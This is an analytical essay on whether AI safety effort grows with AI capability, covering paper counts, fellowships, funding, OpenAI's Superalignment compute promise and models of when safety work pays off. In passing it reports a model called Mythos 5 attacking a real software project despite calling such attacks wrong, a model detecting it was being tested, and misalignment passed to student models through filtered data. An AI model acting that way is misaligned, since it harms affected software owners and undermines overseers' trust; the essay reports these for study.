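About nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, and their topics suggest that opportunity and commercial need mattered a lot. Most deal with understanding, training, attacking and protecting the models that people already use. Companies have a commercial interest in much of this work because a chatbot that anyone can trick into giving dangerous instructions is a poor product. If fear of losing control of AI had been the main motive, more of the papers would presumably deal with deception or with containing a hostile system.

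Direct philanthropic support explains only a small part of the growth. The team searched the safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list that included the leading AI companies. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one (16%). The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The search misses perhaps a tenth of links, far too few to change this conclusion.

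Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, and no other philanthropic funder on the list appears in more than 10. Philanthropy may have had a larger indirect effect. For example, a 2020 grant could have paid for a paper that gave a professor elsewhere an idea in 2024, and the professor would have had no reason to thank the funder.

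These outsiders closely resemble the crowd of ordinary machine-learning researchers that Adam Gleave expected in 2019. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey in which 72% of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences wanted the field to give safety research more priority. The potential supply of safety researchers may therefore be much larger than 8% of papers would suggest, although researchers who want more safety work may not switch to it themselves.

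Fashion could also produce a few years of growth like this, and researchers can leave a fashionable subject as quickly as they joined it. The US government's retreat from AI safety in 2025 was a partial test of whether research would decline along with political attention. So far it has not, and safety's share of papers kept rising that year and the next.

The data end too early to show any effect of the most recent public alarm about AI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Researchers who switched to safety because of these events will mostly publish in 2027 or later.

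### How much of the research concerns systems beyond human oversight

Counting papers weights a better filter for today's chatbots and a method for supervising superhuman AI equally. Most forecasts of catastrophe concern superhuman AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If that is right, a paper can make current models noticeably safer and still do little to reduce the main danger.

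The classifier sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subjects:

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how models work internally | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build protections against harmful use | 199 |
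| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Monitoring | Watch models' reasoning and actions for trouble | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 |
| Control | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 9 |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned models on purpose to study them | 5 |
| Seven other subjects | | 166 |

Scalable oversight, monitoring, scheming, control and model organisms are the research topics most directly relevant to systems that are more capable than their overseers or are trying to deceive them. Together they account for 265 papers, which is 11% of safety papers and about 0.5% of all papers the conferences accepted. Including all interpretability papers raises the share of safety papers to 40%.

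How much interpretability research to count as safety work is a matter of judgement. A tool that reads a model's internal states could reveal a motive that its behaviour conceals, much as Anthropic's tools detected a model's awareness that it was being tested. But research into how a small model does arithmetic may never help to find concealed motives. Alignment training is similarly hard to classify. It is clearly relevant if the results carry over to more capable systems, but Mythos 5 could say that an attack was wrong and then carry it out.

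The team did not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because it found that language models judge this poorly and that human judges can disagree too. The 11% and 40% are therefore rough bounds that could be wrong in either direction. A red-teaming paper might matter more than most of the work on scheming.

The very low paper counts for some subjects partly reflect where people publish. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities account for only 55 papers, yet McAleese lists about 100 people at three organisations that specialise in evaluations. Control research looks small in both papers and people. McAleese counts 11 people working on it, 10 of them at Redwood Research, but he assigns each organisation a single speciality and so misses control teams inside larger ones.

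A forecaster who relies on rising effort would want to see growth in the research areas relevant to more capable systems. Several of these areas, including monitoring and research on deception, have grown from almost nothing since 2022, so researchers seem to be responding to newer dangers. These areas are still a small part of the field, and most of its growth has been in other subjects.

### Many applicants, few mentors

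A shortage of willing beginners does not limit the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Automated scoring removed most applicants before any mentor reviewed them. Mentors then ranked 189 candidates they might take, and 63 of those went on a waiting list.

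AI safety fellowships expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese had found in the entire field a year earlier. Some graduates will have attended more than one programme, and others won't stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and shorter or remote programmes probably place a smaller share.

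By McAleese's figures, the field had been growing by about 230 people a year. If 1,000 of the 2026 graduates wanted permanent jobs, employers would have to expand more than four times as fast to hire them all.

Good trainees can contribute early. Anthropic describes a project in which fellows showed that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering, but only when teacher and student came from the same base model. This is a warning for any developer that trains new models on the output of old ones.

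Most beginners need supervision, however, and experienced people are scarce. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this scarcity makes organisations extremely selective. They look for people who can work independently from the start, because nobody has time to train them. He also found that advances in AI were shifting demand further towards senior staff. Research managers and people who can run a growing organisation's operations are especially hard to find. Assessing grants also takes skilled staff, and only an estimated 30–60 people worldwide do this for AI safety.

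MATS has roughly 100 mentors for each group of 120 fellows, which shows how much senior time the training takes. Mentors need years of research experience, so a field can't produce them quickly. If gaining that experience takes five years, most of the mentors trained within the field by 2027 will have to come from people who entered it by 2022, when McAleese counted only about 300 technical researchers. A sudden rise in concern could bring in many times more applicants than the fellowships have places for, without adding to this pool of experienced researchers.

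The quickest way around the delay is to recruit people who are already senior in other fields, and programmes have begun to try this. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two additions from autumn 2026: a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals. The Anthropic placements last six weeks to six months, so even these recruits will need time to learn a new subject before they can supervise others in it.

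## Money and computing power devoted to safety

A funder can double its budget within a year, much faster than the field can train mentors, so safety funding should grow in response to danger sooner than the safety workforce does. This has happened with funding from outside the AI companies. The companies control far more money and most of the computing power, but they disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether safety's share of either is rising.

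### Philanthropic funding since 2024

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and bringing new people into the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

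The head of this grantmaking gave reasons that closely match the rising-effort assumption. Progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of AI had made it seem more likely that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. AI's growing usefulness was therefore enough to prompt a lot of funding without a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also expected new donors to enter the field, and wanted organisations to be large enough to spend the donors' money well. Since organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money today worth more than the same money in two years.

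These totals are commitments, and some of the grants cover several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three. If Coefficient paid every commitment in three equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the grant, its commitments from 2024 to 2026 would produce about $506 million of payments in 2026, roughly half the headline figure, and at least $450 million in 2027.

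Other funders are growing too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, gives these estimates, many of them best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
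| Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $6M | $30M |
| Total | $541M | $1,780M |

The total more than triples from 2025 to 2026, but the 2026 figures are less reliable. The Longview figure is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is extrapolated from about $130 million in announced grants. Without the foundation, and with only Longview's first half, the 2026 total is about $1.36 billion, still two and a half times the 2025 total. Some money is also counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because the two define AI safety differently.

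Adding the funding that recipients announce to funders' own totals would count the same money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that a safety research group secured in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

More than half of the expected 2026 total comes from Coefficient, so growth in AI safety funding depends heavily on one organisation and its main donors continuing to see the problem as urgent. Nuclear peace work depended on the MacArthur Foundation in a similar way until the foundation left the field.

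It is also unclear how much additional research the money will buy. Coefficient Giving reports that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. It encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries so they can compete for talented people. Some of the increase will therefore go to paying existing researchers more. That may stop them from leaving for capability work, but research will grow less than the budget does.

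Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was already senior in the field, as chief scientist of AISI, so the grant adds to the field mainly through the people he can now hire. Coefficient also gave $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, with the aim of bringing in experienced people from outside the field. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

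### Public funding in Britain

Government grants for alignment research have grown too, from a much lower base. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, mostly to build the government's own expertise. Two years later, AISI started a fund of over £15 million for outside alignment researchers (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). In the government press release for the launch, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

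By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

That is an 80% rise in about seven months, and AISI has awarded the money to named projects. But the round is worth roughly $36 million, less than a quarter of Coefficient's grant to Resolution, and companies and philanthropists provided part of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes an earlier AISI scheme that gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each. That scheme adds little to alignment funding because it mostly concerned the resilience of systems such as healthcare and financial markets.

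### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, could in principle outspend every other safety funder. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

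The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 0.025% of the foundation's year-end assets, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts none of the $41 million as AI safety funding.

The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience". Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, expects it to invest the money "in the years ahead". Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion within a year across four programmes. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

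Only part of this money is for safety, and a smaller part is for alignment. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. Zaremba does not say how the foundation divides the money among these four areas, but an even split would give model safety about $33 million.

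If OpenAI's products become more capable and valuable, its foundation will have more money to give, whether or not anyone notices danger. This gives some support to the assumption that alignment effort will grow with AI capability. But the foundation's directors still have to decide to spend the money on safety, and they control a company whose value depends partly on how fast it develops AI.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

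OpenAI once made a specific promise to put computing power into alignment. On 5 July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead it.

When OpenAI announced the new team, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", to be spent on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. OpenAI described the team as its main bet on basic research, but expected many other teams to contribute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

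OpenAI's promise to safety covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though people often remember it as 20% of all its computing power. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, 20% of it is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of capacity two years later. OpenAI could then have kept its promise in full while safety's share of its computing power fell by about nine tenths. The true share could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

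Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, it would have amounted to about 0.5% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025.

### The end of the team

Six sources told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20% on any of these readings. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

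Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever announced his own departure. In posts that day, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) also quotes him saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it, and gave its members other jobs in the company.

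The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The first account would mean that the team's resources depended on one person's standing, while the second would mean that OpenAI gave the work lower priority than it had announced, even while Sutskever was there to defend it.

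OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Researchers who work alongside product teams may find it easier to get safety measures into the product, but the change also makes their work harder for outsiders to count and harder to protect when product deadlines approach.

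### Who the 20% was for

In a July 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to devote computing power to safety and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was dedicating to AI safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI also wrote that the promise had always applied to safety work across the company, not just to one team. Altman made the same point in a public post that NDTV reproduced. OpenAI's reply to the senators did not say how much computing power it had used for safety.

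The 2023 announcement allows three readings of who should have received the 20%:

- The Superalignment team alone. The opening lines suggest this, because they announce the team and the computing power together.
- Any team working on superintelligence alignment. The more detailed passage supports this most directly.
- All safety work at OpenAI. This is the reading Altman and the company gave in 2024.

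The second reading fits the text best. OpenAI was right that it hadn't promised the whole 20% to one team, but the announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting that existing work towards the 20% would have let OpenAI meet the target partly with work it was going to do anyway.

The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. The sources' accounts show that it failed to give its main alignment team the computing power when the team asked for it. A forecaster who assumed that the 20% was already going to alignment would have been badly wrong about the first year.

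### Company resources since 2024

OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, later in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified in a 2026 trial that the company had told her it would dissolve it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that Campbell left because she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do.

OpenAI has also added resources. In April 2026 it launched a fellowship for outside safety researchers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) groups this with similar programmes at other companies, though some of those cover AI research in general. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment and its monitoring from inside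 the company. This adds skilled people who would not appear in a count of OpenAI's own staff. Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the pilot much more restrictive.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, under which it would have stopped developing more capable systems if its safety measures were not ready. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision.

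Dropping the commitment to pause took no money or staff away from safety, and Anthropic may well have increased both since. But a pause would have given safety researchers more time, and probably more of the company's computing power, when a danger appeared. Without a binding rule to trigger that shift, a forecaster has to predict what Anthropic's leaders will decide under competitive pressure.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had told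 him the problem was how he did it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Three people would be 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff by Mentat's count, but 20% of its technical safety researchers by McAleese's. The indirect effect could matter more. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and a company where researchers hesitate to report problems gets less from the same number of people. No public evidence yet shows whether others have left or turned down jobs because of it.

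Researchers who leave a company may stay in the field. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and has set up a programme to find and fund them. But those who left would lose direct access to the most advanced models, and with it the chance to change how a company trains those models.

### Total, share and gap

Safety funding can grow quickly while shrinking as a share of AI spending and falling further behind it in dollars. The table compares Coefficient's commitments with two measures of the industry's growth: the capital spending that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports in its annual results, and OpenAI's annualised revenue. Friar gave the revenue figures for 2024 and 2025, and EconoTimes reports the latest one, for the end of November 2026.

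| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI safety commitments | $168M | $351M | over $1B, expected |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $52.5B | $91.4B | $175–185B, forecast in February |
| Commitments as a share of that spending | 0.32% | 0.38% | about 0.56% |
| Gap between the two | $52B | $91B | about $179B |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6B | $20B | $50B |
| Commitments as a share of that revenue | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

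Coefficient's safety commitments grew about sixfold in two years, while Alphabet's spending grew about 3.4-fold, though the dollar gap between them more than tripled. The commitments would still have grown faster than Alphabet's spending in 2026 unless Alphabet spent more than about $260 billion that year. OpenAI's revenue grew more than eightfold over the same two years, faster than the commitments, although the commitments grew slightly faster in the second year.

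Neither comparison measures capability research exactly. Alphabet's data centres also serve ordinary products such as search, and revenue isn't spending. Coefficient is only one funder, and because it makes multi-year grants, its payments have probably grown more slowly than its commitments. Still, the table shows that the same increase can look like progress or decline, depending on which denominator a forecaster chooses.

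The dollar gap is the least useful of the three measures for judging the risk. Alignment researchers don't need to spend as much as a data centre costs to solve a problem. The gap matters where the two sides compete for the same people and chips, because companies with far more money can raise the price of both.

The largest uncertainty is how much the companies themselves spend on safety. In a letter about OpenAI's finances, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed the company's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. One per cent of those two contracts is $5.5 billion, about three times what philanthropists on the bulletin's list expected to give in 2026, though the contracts last for several years. A small increase or decrease in the share of computing power OpenAI devotes to safety could therefore outweigh most of the growth in philanthropy.

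Staff numbers don't show how much computing power goes to safety. In Olson's tally, 3.4% of employees across four companies worked on safety, but one researcher training large models may use more computing power than a hundred colleagues writing policy. None of the leading companies regularly publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety, let alone to alignment. To show whether that share is rising, they would need to report it every year under a fixed definition that separates alignment research from product safety. Without such reports, outsiders won't be able to check whether OpenAI kept its four-year promise, which ends in July 2027.

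## What effort made late can achieve

Suppose many more people and much more money go into safety, but mostly when dangerous systems are only a few years away. Researchers who start then have an advantage over earlier ones, who had to guess what those systems would be like. But those who start late also have less time, and adding people does not speed up every kind of work.

### Which work can wait

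Toby Ord set out this trade-off in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He described five effects:

| Effect | How it works | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People far from a threat can't see its details, so they may work on the wrong thing | Late work |
| Course setting | Correcting a field's direction saves more wasted work the sooner it happens | Early work |
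| Self-improvement | People and organisations that gain skills or influence early have longer to use them | Early work |
| Growth | Early work attracts people and money, which attract more | Early work |
| Serial depth | Some research has stages that must follow one another | Early work |

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it could address the wrong risk, duplicate what mainstream researchers would do anyway, or take far longer than it would with later tools. He thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of future work. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly general groundwork, with more direct research in the decades after. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that earns enough academic respect to attract other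 researchers.

The difficulty of seeing far ahead supports the rising-effort assumption, because researchers who work later should waste less of their time. But a late surge in effort depends on earlier groundwork, such as training the mentors that newcomers will need.

Ord based his timetable on a survey whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Someone who expects fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo does, should conclude from Ord's reasoning that the time for direct work has already come.

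### Why each doubling counts about the same

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) models some of these considerations mathematically. It starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. If every order of magnitude of difficulty is about equally likely, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total resources people put in before the deadline.

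An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers has already spent 4,000 researcher-years on alignment without solving it. The total it needs could be anything from there up to 4 million. The chance that a total of x researcher-years is enough is then

chance = log(x ÷ 4,000) ÷ log(1,000)

Each doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points. The next 4,000 researcher-years therefore add as much as the 8,000 after them.

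If effort grows at 25% a year, which is within the range of estimates for the real field, it doubles in about 3.1 years. With a three-year deadline, effort doubles about once, and the chance of success is about 10%. With a twenty-year deadline, it doubles more than six times, and the chance is about 65%.

A sudden surge in researchers can make up some of the difference. If the field grew to 10,000 researchers tomorrow and stayed there for three years, the chance of success would be 31% instead of 10%. To reach 65% in three years, it would need about 114,000 researchers straight away. That is over a hundred times the starting number, but Adam Gleave expected growth on that scale. If he is right about the number, and the new researchers all arrive at once and work as well as the existing ones, three years of work could achieve as much as twenty.

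The logarithm comes from not knowing how difficult alignment is, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially. If researchers knew that alignment would take about 50,000 researcher-years, a surge that brought the total to 34,000 would almost certainly fail, and one that brought it to 60,000 would probably succeed.

### Preparing for AI that comes soon

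Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to compare two kinds of safety work. One prepares for human-level AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon), and the other for its arrival 20 to 70 years away (L, for later). His first model gives the value of a little extra work on S divided by the value of the same amount on L:

value ratio = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, and n is how relevant today's work would be to it, which allows for nearsightedness. The last term, r, is the total work that each problem will have received by the time people need a solution. It appears as a reciprocal because extra work helps less when more has already been done.

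Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The median for the probabilities was 0.22, so AI arriving later seemed between four and five times as likely. The median for relevance was 1.5, and the median for total work was 10, in both cases favouring work on S:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

Extra work on the less likely problem was therefore about three times as valuable, mainly because so few people would have time to work on it.

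This calculation counts only the direct value of the work and assumes that it has no influence on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially and attracts more work, so somebody who raises the total done so far by 1% also raises every later total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is near or far. Future totals drop out of the comparison, leaving only the probabilities and the amount of work each problem has received so far, h:

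value ratio = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66

On this measure, work on L was about one and a half times as valuable as work on S. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

The estimates varied too much for either result to be conclusive. In the first model, combining the lowest answers to each question gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. His twenty-year period also ends in 2035. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is three times as likely to arrive before then as in the following fifty years would replace the median of 0.22 with 3. If the other medians stayed the same, the two results would become 45 and 9.

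The 10 in the first calculation is a version of the rising-effort assumption, because the researchers expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work. Rising effort therefore reduces the risk much more if AI comes late than if it comes early. A forecaster who uses the same figure for the remaining risk in every scenario will be too optimistic about the early ones. In the invented example above, effort grew at the same rate in both cases, but the chance of solving alignment was 65% with a twenty-year deadline and 10% with a three-year one.

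### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, the economist Robin Hanson argued for delaying most safety work because people will know more about the problem later and, if they save their resources, will have more to spend on it. He pointed out that engineers analyse failures that have never happened, such as a burst pipe in a nuclear plant, but they need a detailed design to work from. He compared early alignment research to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war or social media addiction.

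Hanson thought somebody should always be checking whether it was time to start working on alignment, and that 100 people, or perhaps even 10, would be enough. He also worried that warning too early would lead people to ignore later warnings. Enthusiasts have said for decades that the time for space colonisation has come, and he expected people to dismiss them even when they are finally right.

Hanson's advice depends on AI progressing gradually. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he accepted that early work makes more sense if one small team's system could overtake the rest of the world within hours or months, a scenario he thought unlikely. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he asked why so many people who also rejected that scenario still treated AI risk as urgent. Shah wrote that he agreed with almost all of Hanson's 2019 case, even though it implied that he shouldn't be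 doing safety research.

Cotton-Barratt's model partly supports Hanson. If everybody knew the deadline, only the total amount of work would matter, and a funder who invested money first could buy more of it. But nobody knows the deadline. At a real return of 3% a year, money grows by only 9% in three years and takes more than 23 years to double. Saving therefore achieves least if AI comes soon, which is also when an extra dollar would be most useful. Labour is even harder to save, since a researcher who takes this year off can't do two years of work next year.

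Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies to a later version of his argument, in which people in 1500 try to plan how to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations. It accepts that the comparison is legitimate but denies that it fits the present situation with AI.

By 2026, events had met much of Hanson's condition for starting work. Researchers had actual systems to study, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project while its developer's partners were testing it. Hanson could still answer that these failures need ordinary repairs, and that a system capable of taking over the world remains too abstract to plan for. But if such a system is only a few years away, researchers who wait for its details will have very little time to use them.

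### Work that more people can't shorten

In the discussion of his 2017 essay, Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they take. Of his five effects, Ord was least certain about serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it matters far more than that. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could finish those in 25 years, but 4,000 people couldn't finish them any sooner.

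In this example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Soares had in mind researchers who justify advancing AI by saying they advance alignment even more.

The 25-year figure is invented, and the argument depends on whether any part of alignment really is that slow. Soares expects the slow part to be conceptual. He thinks fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation has to learn before anyone can replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a five-year rush won't be enough, however many people work on it. He accepts that other work, such as observing how current systems behave, is much easier to divide among researchers.

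A commenter objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide, and that engineers speed up a great deal in wartime. The objection is fair for the part of alignment that already resembles engineering. For instance, AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 within months. The objection is less reassuring for the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, because researchers don't yet agree on what a solution would look like.

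Another commenter doubted that the timing of AI mattered as much as Soares thought. This commenter considered the important period to be the time between people understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and AI becoming strongly superintelligent, and estimated that each doubling of that period might add 0.5–1% to the value of the future. Stretching it from one year to four would then add 1–2%, a worthwhile gain but a much smaller effect than Soares's all-or-nothing deadline implies.

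Soares has also argued that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", because each tends to start a new line of research instead of speeding up someone else's. If every line would take 30 years to succeed, starting more lines wouldn't produce a solution sooner.

Pursuing more lines of research at once helps if some would succeed much sooner than others. Suppose every line would eventually succeed, and the time each one needs is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 55 years. On average, a single line takes 30 years, but the fastest of nine takes only 10. If the range is 25 to 35 years, the fastest of nine still takes 26 on average. Adding many researchers late is therefore most useful if a quick solution exists and nobody has looked for it yet.

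The amount of work that must be done serially can also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort is limited either by the effort available or by the means of dividing and coordinating it, whichever is scarcer. A factory with an accurate simulator could test many improvements at once instead of one after another. Better simulations of dangerous behaviour might do the same for alignment, though someone would have to build them before the influx of researchers.

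### Bostrom's case for going fast and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligent AI if waiting makes it safer but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would usually be willing to wait longer.

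In the basic version, a launch today would have a probability p₀ of killing everyone. Safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so the risk after t years is

P(t) = p₀·(1 − g)^t

Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which means a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and most disease and lower the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400. The waiting time that gives people the most expected years of life is

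t = (1/r)·ln[p₀·(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

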